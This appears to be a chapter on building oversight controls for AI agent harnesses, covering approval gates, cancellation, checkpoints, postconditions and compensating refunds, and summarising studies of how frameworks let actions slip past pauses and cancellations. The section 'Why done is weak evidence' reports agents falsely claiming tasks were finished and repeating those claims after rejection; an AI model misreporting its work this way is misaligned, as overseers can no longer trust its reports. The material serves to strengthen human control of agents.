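Blocking an account closure on Monday works only if the harness can really hold an action back. Most developers get that ability from a framework, a toolkit that runs the agent's tool calls and supplies functions for pausing, approving and cancelling. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, lists four guarantees that an operator would expect from those functions:

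1. While the job waits for a person's decision, no gated effect happens.
2. A rejected effect never happens.
3. When the job resumes, each intended effect happens at most once.
4. Once the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect lands.

Khan treats an effect as happening at its commit point. A program can therefore keep computing after a refund is cancelled without breaking any guarantee, as long as the refund never goes out.

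The frameworks don't promise all of this in writing. Khan infers it from function names and documentation. For example, the documentation for LangGraph, a popular framework, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points" (a graph is a workflow of steps and branches). Khan calls the gap between expected and actual behavior a contract mismatch, and leaves the developers to judge whether each case is a bug.

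### How an effect slips through

Suppose the model requests the refund for customer 8841 and the email confirming it in the same turn. The framework runs both calls in parallel, and only the refund requires approval. The approval request suspends the refund's branch, but the email's branch continues. By the time the manager refuses the refund, the customer has read that it is coming. The manager can't prevent this by answering faster, because the email goes out before the framework returns control to anyone who could answer.

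Resuming a paused step can repeat actions it has already taken, because some frameworks run the step again from its first line. If one step pays the refund and then asks whether to send the email, the customer gets £15 before the pause and another £15 when the manager says yes.

Cancellation often fails because of worker threads, which let a program do a slow task alongside its main work. Cancelling the main work doesn't necessarily stop the thread, so the manager's screen can show "cancelled" while the thread finishes its call to the payment provider.

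A timeout can mislead the person supervising the agent, because it may limit only how long the harness waits, while the tool keeps running. If the harness stops waiting for a slow refund after 30 seconds, the refund may still go through at 40 seconds. If the harness has retried by then, the customer may be refunded twice.

### Tests on six frameworks

For each failure, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show it and decided in advance what would count as a violation. The tests used ordinary functions instead of a language model, and these functions logged each effect.

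| Framework | Parallel effect during a pause | Effect repeated on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
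| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | No, but it reports the timeout late |

CrewAI has no approval gate to test because it asks for human feedback only after the tool has run. It also reports a timeout to the caller only after the overdue work has finished and taken effect. Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph have no built-in timeout for a run, so Khan used an external deadline for both.

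Frameworks can avoid some of these failures, as the "No" entries show. The three frameworks that don't repeat effects save the results of completed work and reuse them when they resume. OpenAI's toolkit rejects a timeout on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, so a developer discovers the problem while building the agent.

Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find out which effects escape. Each workflow had one approval gate and one to three effects. LangGraph works in rounds, and in each round it starts all the ready branches at the same time.

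| Position of the effect | Effects that ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| In the same round as the gate, on another branch | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| Downstream of the gate | 0 of 363 |

In LangGraph, at least, a gate reliably blocks the steps that follow it on its own branch. The shop should therefore put a gate directly before every refund and every email, rather than rely on one approval request to pause everything else.

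Developers often suggest moving to a durable-execution engine, which logs each completed step so that a job can continue after a crash. Khan tested Temporal, a well-known one, and found that it prevented repeated effects. Even after Khan shut down the program doing the work and had a new one replay the job's whole history, the effect happened only once. But a parallel effect still happened during the pause, and effects could still happen after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal isn't advertised as pausing other branches while one waits, so these results reflect its design rather than a failure to work as advertised.

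### How often models trigger the failure

An effect can escape through a parallel branch only if the calls are requested together, which depends on the model in workflows where the model chooses the calls. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookups. GPT-4o requested the consequential action alongside a lookup in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

Khan next took three tasks that had produced this pattern and ran them with four models connected to LangGraph. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3, 26 for Claude and none for DeepSeek. This happened every time a model requested the calls together, but the test almost guaranteed it because the workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the refund tool itself asked for approval, only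 the lookups would run during the pause, and they would do no harm. The 215 therefore mostly reflects how often these models request calls together, on tasks chosen because they do, in a workflow that put the approval step in the wrong place.

In more ordinary work, the models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on a customer-service benchmark written by other researchers. Of these, 71 contained a consequential action, and none of those also contained a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with consequential actions, while Claude never did.

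However, that habit is no protection, because it depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that naturally involve two actions, such as deploying software and telling colleagues about it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Closing an account and writing to its owner is the same kind of task.

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, Khan, who also built the fix it recommends. Khan looked for failures in real use too and found 13 direct reports in the frameworks' public issue trackers: five about approvals on parallel branches, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. Nobody reported an action running while they were still deciding whether to approve it, although an operator might never notice. The framework tests are more persuasive than the live runs because anyone can repeat them without a model and get the same result.

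### A gate outside the framework

A framework that pauses only one of several parallel branches can make every branch that has effects wait, let the other effects through, as these frameworks do, or consult a separate component at the moment of each effect. Making the branches wait loses the speed of working in parallel. Khan's repair, SoundGate, consults a separate component, which it puts in a program outside the framework. The framework's developers could build in the same check, but with an external gate the shop doesn't have to wait for them, and it can keep using the gate if it changes frameworks.

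The shop adds a short wrapper to each tool, 22 lines in Python. Before doing anything to the outside world, the wrapper submits the effect to SoundGate, and it goes ahead only if SoundGate releases it. SoundGate keeps lists of cancelled jobs, released effects, rejected effects and effects waiting for a decision. It handles each submission in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the job, refuse.
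2. If SoundGate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, add it to the released list and let it go ahead.

The order means an approval can't revive a cancelled job. When a decision arrives for a held effect, SoundGate releases the effect only if the decision is an approval and the job is still live. It also checks a cryptographic code on every decision, so that another program can't forge the manager's approval. These checks don't establish whether the facts behind the approval still hold, so the shop still needs approval binding and its last check of the facts.

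SoundGate has no command for pausing a whole job. A deactivation that the shop allows without individual approval passes at step 5, even while the manager is considering a refund. To support one, the harness would have to mark every new effect as needing approval until the manager resumes the job.

Khan's first version got the five checks wrong, even though they look simple. Random testing showed that if a tool resubmitted a held effect with the approval requirement switched off, SoundGate released it, and a later approval could release it again. A program that explores every possible order of events found that a late rejection left an effect on both the released and rejected lists. After the fixes, Khan checked a mathematical model of the gate across about 75 million states and found no violations. The code matched the model in 12 million random operations, which is good evidence but not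 proof that the two always match.

### One refund through pause, rejection and a late retry

For example, the refund to customer 8841 would need approval if the shop requires it for each refund. The job is labeled "closures" and the refund is labeled "refund:8841".

| Time | What happens | What SoundGate does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | The refund tool submits the refund | Holds it |
| 10:41 | The connection drops and the tool submits it again | Keeps the one hold |
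| 10:43 | The manager sees that the customer has placed an order, and rejects the refund | Adds it to the rejected list |
| 10:44 | The framework resumes, reruns the step from its start and submits the refund again | Refuses, because she rejected it |
| 10:45 | The manager cancels the job | Marks the job as cancelled and drops anything on hold |
| 10:46 | A leftover worker thread tries the refund once more | Refuses, because she cancelled the job |

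No money is transferred. If the manager had approved the refund at 10:43, the duplicate check would have stopped the rerun a minute later from issuing it again, and the customer would have received £15 once.

Even a successful rejection stops only one effect, so the harness also has to identify which earlier ones to reverse. In this case, the harness deactivated the account before it proposed the refund, so customer 8841 now has a balance, an order on the way and no access to the account.

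SoundGate also doesn't limit how long an effect stays on hold. Khan added a small program that sends a rejection when time runs out. In a test with a half-second limit, the held effect never ran, even after a late approval. The shop could use a program like this to enforce the expiry time in its proposal record.

### Choosing the idempotency key

SoundGate recognizes a retry by its idempotency key, a stable label for one intended effect. Khan describes three ways to produce this key. A developer can name the effect in the code, as with "refund:8841". The wrapper can compute a label from the tool's arguments, which are the same when a step reruns with the same inputs. Or the wrapper can use the identifier that the framework gives each call, but this fails if the framework issues a new identifier on every rerun.

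The choice of label affects what a rejection covers. If the label is "refund:8841", the manager's refusal covers any amount for that customer in this job. If the label is computed from the arguments, the agent can propose £14 after she has refused £15, and SoundGate will hold it as a new request. She may want this if she only objected to the amount.

Only some errors in the keys fail safely, contrary to Khan's description. If two different refunds share a key, SoundGate refuses the second, and someone will probably notice. But if each attempt at the same refund gets a new key, SoundGate treats a retry as a separate refund. If the shop requires approval, the manager at least sees the request again, but otherwise the customer is paid twice.

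SoundGate detects duplicates only within one job, so it can miss them when a job is revised. Suppose the manager changes the rule after 400 refunds, and the harness cancels the old job and starts a new one. If the new plan mistakenly includes any of those 400 customers, SoundGate won't block a second refund, because it has no record of the first under the new job. Payment services often accept their own idempotency keys, so the shop should also send the provider a key for each refund that stays the same across revisions.

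All this ensures that a refund happens *at most* once, which is weaker than exactly once. SoundGate records the release before the tool acts. If the shop's server crashes between the two, SoundGate refuses the next attempt as a duplicate, and the customer gets nothing. That is usually better than refunding twice, since the shop can still pay later if it finds out that the money is missing.

### Every effect has to pass through the gate

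Like a proposal record, SoundGate protects only the calls that go through it, so an email tool that a developer forgot to wrap bypasses it. Finding every call that bypasses it in a large codebase is probably more work than writing the wrapper. Khan provides a program that searches the code for direct calls to known tools, but it misses calls constructed at runtime and calls inside third-party packages.

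Having the operating system enforce the rule is safer. Khan used two Linux features to restrict a tool's process so that it could reach only SoundGate's network address. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, instead of silently sending emails. The restricted tool could no longer contact the payment provider, so the shop would need a separate program to pass on released refunds. Files and memory that programs share on the same machine need further restrictions, because network rules don't cover them.

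If SoundGate itself is down, the wrappers must refuse to act. Otherwise, a crash would open every gate in the shop.

### What the gate costs

In the same live experiment, with every effect routed through SoundGate, no effects got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. A gate that blocked everything would achieve the same result, but SoundGate also let approved work proceed. In 20 customer-service episodes with immediate approval, it released all 20 changes that the agent submitted. The median time per change was 1.1 milliseconds, in episodes that lasted more than half a minute. Success on individual tasks differed in both directions between runs with and without the gate, and 20 episodes are too few to rule out a small effect.

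When SoundGate saves each decision to disk before answering, a single client waits about 10 milliseconds per request, so the 3,600 actions in the dormant-accounts job would spend about 35 seconds at the gate in total. With 128 clients at once, it handled about 12,000 requests a second. Keeping the lists only in memory cuts the time to about 53 microseconds per request, but a crash would erase the record of which refunds had gone out. The manager's response time matters far more than any of these delays.

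### Cooperative cancellation and safe points

SoundGate can refuse an effect but doesn't stop the program that requested it. That program may be holding a database lock or halfway through a refund. The harness has two ways to stop the program.

One option is to kill the process, so that the operating system ends the program at once, whatever it is doing. Yue did this on her Mac mini, and for a runaway agent it may be the only choice. But if the payment provider has just accepted the £15 and the tool hasn't yet recorded it, killing the tool leaves the shop's database showing a £15 balance that nobody owes. Killing a local process also doesn't stop work that it has handed to another machine.

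The alternative is cooperative cancellation. The harness sets a stop signal, and the program checks for it at safe points, where it can stop with a complete record of what it has and hasn't done. In the dormant-accounts job, there is a safe point before each action, once the harness has recorded the result of the previous one. There is no safe point between sending a refund request and receiving the response, because disconnecting then wouldn't reverse the refund and would lose the confirmation.

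The weakness is that a program keeps running if it never checks for the cancellation signal. Temporal delivers the signal to a running tool only when the tool sends a heartbeat, a regular message that it is still working. In Khan's test, a tool without heartbeats completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation, while the same tool with heartbeats stopped in time. Cancellation also depends on the programming language. Python can interrupt some functions whenever they pause to wait for something, which explains why Khan's cancellations worked for those functions but failed on worker threads. In JavaScript, even the equivalent functions kept running.

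A "cancelled" message may therefore mean only that the framework has accepted the request. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several systems. In A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other work, a cancel request is not guaranteed to succeed. LangGraph stops the process running the job, but a tool call may already have started. In AutoGen, Microsoft's older framework, some tools stop at once, while others run to the end.

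For the shop, a reasonable order is:

1. Tell the gate to refuse all new effects from the job.
2. Signal the running tools to stop at their next safe point.
3. Wait a fixed time, long enough for the payment provider to answer a request already sent.
4. Kill whatever is still running.
5. List every effect whose outcome is unknown.

The screen should read "stopping" until the fourth step is over. Because the gate closes first, a tool that doesn't respond to the signal can keep running but can't send another refund through its wrapper.

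### Saving a job so that it can resume

A pause may outlast the program that was running the job, since servers restart and people may take days to respond. The harness therefore saves a checkpoint, a stored state from which the work can continue. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, when a step calls the framework's interrupt function, LangGraph saves the workflow's state under an identifier and waits indefinitely. When someone supplies an answer with the same identifier, LangGraph loads the state and runs the interrupted step again *from its beginning*. In Khan's 1,000 random workflows, the step that contained the gate reran every time.

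LangChain therefore advises developers to put effects after the approval request, or in a separate step, and to make any earlier effect safe to repeat. It also advises them to recheck outside facts after a long wait. Even then, a step that pays a refund and fails before it finishes may pay it again when LangGraph retries the step.

Splitting steps can be a nuisance, but it is worth the trouble when money is involved. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer complains that it feels like "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer had found an internal marker that shows whether a step is resuming, but the marker also switches on when LangGraph retries a failed step.

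Other frameworks save different things. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a system in which the agent writes a program and the harness pauses the program before any call that needs approval. Once someone approves the call, the harness reruns the program from the top but reuses the saved results of completed calls, so only the approved call and those after it actually run. Pending approvals survive when the agent's process shuts down, and Cloudflare's workflows can wait for months unless the developer sets a time limit. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a similar pause before a tool call, but the developer has to add a component that stores the session if each request may reach a fresh copy of the agent.

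How a framework reruns interrupted steps is worth checking before a long pause. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino*, a manual for another framework, an interrupted step in versions before 0.7.0 reruns with blank input unless the developer saved the original. A refund step could restart with no customer and an amount of zero. Khan also reported a fault in LangGraph: a crash during saving made the same step rerun on one machine but not on another. Other developers reproduced the duplicated effects.

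For each of the 3,600 actions, the checkpoint should record the idempotency key and one of four states: not started, released, confirmed or unknown. If no answer arrived for a refund, the harness should mark it "unknown", because the refund may or may not have gone through. The checkpoint should also include the rules and approvals in force at the time of the pause, so that the harness can compare them with those in force on Monday.

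Returning to an earlier checkpoint needs even more care, because it restores the agent's state but doesn't undo its actions in the outside world. *Airlock* points out that going back in LangGraph reruns every later step. If the shop went back from account 400 to account 300, the agent would try to refund 100 customers a second time, and only the keys would prevent the duplicate refunds.

### Stopping the model server

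The model usually runs on a separate server, which may keep generating output after the harness has stopped waiting for it. Suppose the model is writing refund calls under the old rule when the manager decides that accounts holding more than £50 should stay open. If the model's output still reaches the harness, it may contain a complete request to refund a customer whose account should stay open.

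Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, tested cancellation in vLLM, widely used software for running language models. After they aborted 18 requests, the receiving programs still got a total of 170 tokens of obsolete text that was already waiting in queues. Stopping can also be slow. While the server was reading a long prompt, a replacement request had to wait 3.2 seconds until the old work reached a point where the server could stop it.

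Their system, RETIRE, gives each attempt at a piece of work a version number. Only the current version may deliver text or save results for later use. A revision goes through five stages:

1. Advance: the server makes the new version current and from then on rejects anything the old one produces.
2. Fence: it starts no more work for the old version, and work already running stops at the next safe point inside the model's calculations.
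3. Align: it finds the opening text that the old and new requests share, and checks which stored calculations for that text are complete and safe to reuse.
4. Resume: the new version starts from those calculations and reads only what is different.
5. Reclaim: the server frees the old version's memory in the background.

Neither a pause nor a cancellation starts a new version. The third stage saves time because servers store the model's calculations for text it has already processed. If only the £50 rule has changed, the model doesn't have to reprocess the customer list, provided the list comes before the rule in the prompt.

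In a controlled test with a long prompt, RETIRE cut the wait for the new version's first token by a median of 17%, from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds. Stopping old work sooner reduced the wait by 6% by itself, and reusing calculations reduced it by 10%. In one of the long-prompt tests, the delay before old work stopped fell from 3.2 seconds to 0.13. When vLLM's ordinary cache still held everything the new version needed, RETIRE was 1% to 2% slower.

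The clearest benefit came when people revised their requests repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues used artificial prompts to replay the timing of the busiest two minutes in a month of recorded interruptions to coding agents. Those two minutes included 24 revisions across three pieces of work. With ordinary cancellation, the server delivered about 40,000 tokens of obsolete text, and only 3 of 9 final versions produced any output before the test ended. With RETIRE, it delivered no obsolete text and all 9 produced output. Most revisions would gain less, since they happen at less busy times. When nobody interrupted, RETIRE slowed text generation by about 1%. Zhang and colleagues all work at NVIDIA, which makes the chips in the tests, and they compared RETIRE with only one server program.

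RETIRE governs text and calculations, and leaves tool calls to the harness. If a refund request reaches the harness before the manager's revision, the server can no longer withdraw it. The harness should therefore attach the version number to every tool call and compare it with the current version before submitting the effect to the gate. It can then stop calls written under the old rule, even if their text arrived before the revision.

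## Verifying the result and undoing mistakes

Once the last tool has stopped, the harness has a list of the effects it released, but the list doesn't prove what happened to anyone's account. For the £15 refund to customer 8841, the shop has three separate questions to answer:

1. Did the call return? The payment provider may have replied "accepted", replied with an error, or not replied at all.
2. Did the intended change occur? The balance should now be £0.00, with £15.00 on its way to the right card.
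3. Did anything else change? A forgotten program might have cancelled the customer's gift card when the account became inactive.

A provider can accept a refund and then reject it an hour later because the card has expired. Even if the refund arrives, the customer may still be missing a gift card.

### Why "done" is weak evidence

Agents often declare a task finished when it isn't. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) counted these false claims by small models that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. On 361 desktop tasks, with up to 100 steps each, OpenCUA-7B completed 26% and falsely claimed success on about 241, or two thirds. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, falsely claimed success on about 97 tasks with a limit of 50 steps, partly because it more often got stuck repeating an action. Allowing more steps, or showing the models more of their recent history, reduced some failures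 but led to more false claims of completion.

Asking the agent to think again didn't help much. When a checking prompt rejected Qwen3-VL-30B's claim that it had finished and explained why, the model repeated the claim in 73% of cases. Lee and Choi had more success with sampling four more answers from the same model whenever the agent proposed to stop, and accepting "done" only if all of them agreed. This cut OpenCUA-7B's false claims from 241 to 172 and raised its success rate to 31%, though more runs used up all their steps. Lee and Choi acknowledge that this is not a reliable test of completion. All the answers come from one model looking at one screenshot, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

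These models are much weaker than the ones a shop would probably use, so the two-thirds figure does not apply to agents in general. But even a perfect model would still have part of the problem. If the refund tool returns "accepted", nothing in the agent's input shows whether the card received the money, and the agent has no reason to look at gift cards.

### Postconditions for one account closure

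A postcondition is a statement about the outside world that must be true if the action succeeded. The harness reads the facts from the target system itself, after the action. For the closure of customer 8841's account, the list might be:

| Postcondition | Where the harness reads it |
|---|---|
| The account's status is "inactive" and its balance is £0.00 | The live customer database |
| Exactly one refund exists under this refund's idempotency key, for £15.00, to the original card, and it has not failed | The payment provider's records |
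| The mail server has accepted exactly one closing email to the address on the account, and the email has not bounced | The mail server's log |
| Every other field in the customer's record matches the copy from before the action | The live customer database |
| The customer has no open order, and any gift card is still valid | The order and gift-card systems |
| Across the batch, 20 more accounts are inactive than before, and the new refunds add up to the approved total | The customer database and the provider's records |

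The first three rows cover the intended change, and the others look for unintended ones. The wording matters because "A refund exists" would be true even if the customer had received two refunds. Using the live database also matters, because the copy that many companies keep for reports may be several minutes behind.

No list can cover everything else that might have changed, but batch totals can reveal mistakes involving customers nobody thought to check. If the agent also deactivates a customer outside the batch, every check on customer 8841 will still pass, but the count of deactivated customers will be 21 instead of 20.

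Before the action runs, the harness should take these conditions from the "Expected change" field in the proposal record. If the agent writes them afterwards, it can fit them to whatever happened. Each condition also needs a deadline, because some become true only later. A card refund can take days to arrive, so the harness might release the closing email once the provider has accepted the refund, then check a week later that the refund hasn't failed.

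When a check fails, the agent should not repeat the action until the cause is known. If customer 8841's account is active an hour after the agent tried to close it, the closure may have failed, or the customer may have asked a clerk to reopen the account. In the second case, closing it again would be a mistake.

### When the check itself is interrupted

Suppose the manager pauses the job while the harness is checking account 700. Reading a database changes nothing, so the harness can run the remaining checks later. It only has to record which conditions it has checked and when, and leave the other 500 accounts marked as unchecked.

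Recovery is harder when the harness sends a refund and crashes before it records the reply. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) sets out rules for this case in a system that runs agents. The system saves a record of the intended effect before it sends anything. If it restarts and finds that it sent the request but has no confirmed outcome, the effect stays "unknown". The system may ask the provider for a receipt, if someone has programmed a way to do so. It must not assume that a missing reply means nothing happened, or blindly send the request again.

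For the refund, the harness could work through these steps:

1. Mark the refund as unknown and block any retry.
2. Ask the payment provider for all refunds under this refund's key.
3. If there is one, record whether it succeeded, failed or is still pending.
4. If there is none, wait until a delayed request could no longer arrive, and ask again.
5. If there is still none, allow a retry with the same key, after rechecking the approval and the facts behind it.
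6. If the provider can't give a clear answer, pass the case to a person.

The same caution applies to undoing a refund whose outcome is unknown. If the refund never went out and the harness charges the customer's card £15 to reverse it, the customer pays money they don't owe.

A crash can also interrupt a change to the shop's own files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses how to recover based on how far the task had got. If the agent had prepared the work but no command had run, the system abandons the work. If some commands had run, a person has to review them, because the system can't tell how far they got. If the system was already making approved changes permanent, it compares the real files with a saved list of those changes, then either finishes making them or restores the earlier files.

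### Rolling back to a saved state

Rollback, which restores a saved state, suits files and database rows that the harness controls, provided nobody else has changed them since.

Cordon keeps the agent's changes in a separate store until the task ends, much as Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS does. Rolling back then only requires discarding the store.

Chen and colleagues compared this with undoing the changes in Git. They scripted five tasks in which an agent made a mistake, rolled each one back three times, and checked whether the work could then continue.

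| Method | Median differences left behind | Runs that could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git's "restore" or "reset" command | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git's "reset", then "clean" | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's two ordinary commands left new files behind because Git wasn't tracking them. Adding "clean" removed these files in most tasks, but in one of the five, the agent had changed the permissions on some files, and Git didn't restore those permissions. Cordon's developers chose the five tasks, so the results can't show how often Git would fail in practice. A rollback still needs its own postconditions, because someone who saw only that the tracked files were back to normal could have missed the other 73 differences.

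### Compensation in reverse order

Rollback can't recall money or messages. A refund needs compensation instead, and one pattern for that is the saga, which Zhai and colleagues also drew on. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed it in their 1987 paper "Sagas" as a way to split a long job into smaller transactions. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to language-model agents. If the steps are *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each step *T*ᵢ has a compensation *C*ᵢ. When step *T*ⱼ fails, the system runs

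*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁,

starting with the most recent completed step and working backwards.

The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For one customer, *T*₁ deactivates the account and *T*₂ refunds the balance. If the email then fails, the harness charges the £15 back to the card and restores the balance (*C*₂) before it reactivates the account (*C*₁). If it reactivated the account first, the customer might be able to spend the restored £15 before the card payment failed, and would then have had the money twice.

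The formula contains no *C*ⱼ because it assumes that a failed step has no effect. That is reasonable for a database transaction, but not for a call to a payment provider that never replied. The harness therefore has to determine whether each uncertain effect occurred before it starts compensating.

Each small transaction also becomes visible as soon as it finishes. A clerk may see that an account is inactive and tell the customer before the compensation runs, and the compensation cannot undo that conversation.

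### Undoing part of batch 7

Suppose the manager cancels the job during batch 7 because she found a mistake in the rule for choosing dormant accounts. In this version of the job, the harness starts each refund as soon as it deactivates the account, instead of waiting for all 20. It has deactivated 12 accounts and sent 9 refund requests, but no emails. The provider has confirmed 8 of the refunds but never replied about the ninth.

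Cancelling leaves those 12 customers locked out, and the undo needs its own approval. The harness first deletes any closing emails waiting in the outbox, so that a restart can't send them, and then sorts the 20 accounts:

| Accounts | Current state | Full undo, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Untouched | None |
| 3 | Inactive, no refund sent | Reactivate |
| 8 | Inactive, refund confirmed | Charge the refund back to the card, restore the balance, reactivate |
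| 1 | Inactive, refund unknown | Find out what happened, then treat it as one of the two groups above |

Actions need to be undone in reverse order only within each customer's account, since one customer's refund doesn't depend on another's, so the harness should undo each account separately. If it treated all 21 completed or attempted actions as one sequence, a single declined card could leave the accounts further down the list locked.

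The manager may not want a full undo. The 8 customers with confirmed refunds have their money back, so she could reactivate their accounts and let the refunds stand. This avoids charging 8 cards unexpectedly, which the shop may not have permission to do, and requires only a short message explaining the refund. The preview should show her both options and their consequences.

Under either option, the 12 accounts should be active again. Each customer's balance plus any refund they have kept should equal their balance before the job started. This second check would catch the worst error here, restoring £15 to the account of a customer who still has the £15 refund.

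### Who defines the reversal, and when effects go out

Researchers have built several systems that undo an agent's work. Some release each effect immediately and compensate for it later, while others hold effects back until a check passes.

In SagaLLM, a language model plans the job, and the system carries out each step with an action ready to undo it if a later step fails. Chang and Geng tested it on four scheduling problems that had no outside effects. In one, friends are travelling to a wedding when a traffic accident delays everyone near the airport. The model DeepSeek R1 planned for a driver to leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived at 12:40. SagaLLM avoids this by keeping a permanent record of completed actions outside the model. An undo at the shop needs the same kind of record, because an agent that plans from memory might try to reverse refunds it never sent.

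The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng present example schedules but no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but their table for another model, GPT-o1, shows everyone reaching the wedding 20 minutes early.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) leaves ordinary recovery to a program instead of the agent's planning. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then queries a model for an alternative tool, and finally undoes all completed actions in reverse order. To find the compensating action for a tool, it checks the developer's settings, then the tool publisher's description. If neither specifies one, it queries a language model.

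This is convenient, but two of RAC's rules would be dangerous at the shop. First, if RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless functions, such as printing text to the screen, wouldn't cause errors, but RAC could then skip a sent email and still report a complete rollback. Second, the published procedure stops the rollback with an error at the first compensation that fails, which leaves earlier actions in place. Alternative tools are also a risk. If a card refund fails and the model suggests a bank transfer, the transfer is a new action and needs its own approval.

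Perera and colleagues tested RAC three times each on three problems involving failures that the instructions didn't mention. RAC succeeded in 8 of the 9 runs and SagaLLM in 4. An ordinary agent succeeded in 3 runs when its prompt explained how to recover, and in none when it didn't. However, the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it, so they may not have tested it at its best.

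In the problem most like batch 7, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was set to fail, so the agent then had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in 2 of 3 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of 3 with the more advanced GPT-5.4. These are too few runs to show that stronger models are worse at recovery, but they give little reason to trust RAC with a partial batch. In a separate test without the usual limits, SagaLLM got stuck replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. An undo therefore needs a stop control and a maximum number of actions, which for batch 7 would be 12 reactivations and 9 charges.

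Cordon holds outside effects in an outbox until the task is complete, then checks the whole task and either releases or discards the effects. It tracks which data went into each effect, so it can detect, for example, a message that summarises a file containing a password. In tests on 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful effect, an ordinary agent caused the effect every time. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 before the effect, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The perfect score is unsurprising, because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for and wrote the versions of the rival defences themselves. On samples from two standard sets of harmless tasks, Cordon completed about as many as the ordinary agent.

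The account-closing job can't hold every action until the end. The harness needs the provider's reply to each refund before it can release the email, and the provider can't reply to a request that is still in the outbox. The refunds therefore have to go out earlier, and any mistakes in them have to be undone through compensation.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) defines a unit of agent work whose effects become visible only if its required operations and postconditions succeed. Its system, ACID-Agent, works in short cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. If the check passes, the system keeps the cycle's changes. Otherwise, it discards them and tries again. On 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model. With a stronger model, the scores were 77.4% and 74.2%. These tasks sent nothing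 to the outside world, so they don't test compensation. The checks also rely on error messages, a model's comments and estimates of its confidence, which can't replace looking up a refund in the provider's records.

| System | Who defines the reversal | When outside effects go out | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model, according to Perera and colleagues | At each step | Four scheduling problems | Example schedules, no success rate |
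| RAC | The developer, the tool's publisher or a language model | At each step | Three problems with unannounced failures | 8 of 9 runs, against 4 for SagaLLM |
| Cordon | The harness, which discards changes it has held back | After the whole task passes a check | 45 harmful workflows | Stopped 45, against 14 for existing defences |
| ACID-Agent | The harness, which discards a failed cycle | After a cycle passes, though the test had no outside effects | 104 data-analysis tasks | 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code |

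The results aren't comparable because each test measures something different. For the shop, it seems best to have staff write the reversal for each of the three actions in advance, because there are only three and none of these experiments shows that a language model would choose the right reversal for a live payment.

### What an undo can't restore

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) describes a recovery task in which an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel instead of a private one. The agent deletes the message, checks who can still open the file, reposts the file in the right channel and tells people about the mistake. These steps are sensible, but they can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read the file.

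Other people may also have changed the same records since. Restoring an old copy can erase their work, as Waghmare and Sufi found with files. A compensation is safer if it specifies a change instead of an old value. Suppose customer 8841's account held £15 before the refund, and a clerk has since added £10 as an apology. Setting the balance to £15 would erase the £10, while adding £15 would keep it.

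Compensations can fail too. If a customer's card declines the £15 charge, the harness should record the £15 as outstanding and let a person decide whether to pursue it, rather than keep retrying or mark the account as restored. Pursuing such a small sum may not be worth the annoyance. The outcome of a compensation can also be unknown, in which case the harness needs to look it up as it would for any other payment.

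The agent's memory may not match the restored accounts either. After the harness reactivates the 12 accounts in batch 7, the agent's conversation still contains 12 messages confirming that they are inactive, so the agent may plan its next steps as if they were. Sun and colleagues found that, on one group of data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 90.0% when it discarded failed steps and 78.3% when it kept them in its memory and working files. They changed the memory and the files together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from memory alone.

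RAC instead adds a summary of the failure and the rollback to the agent's input. The two approaches can be combined. If the manager starts a new job with a corrected rule, the harness can leave out the old conversation, give the agent a fresh copy of the account data, and add a short note that the shop reversed batch 7 but let its refunds stand. Without that note, the agent might mistake the £0 balances for an error and try to correct them.

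### Which repairs people prefer

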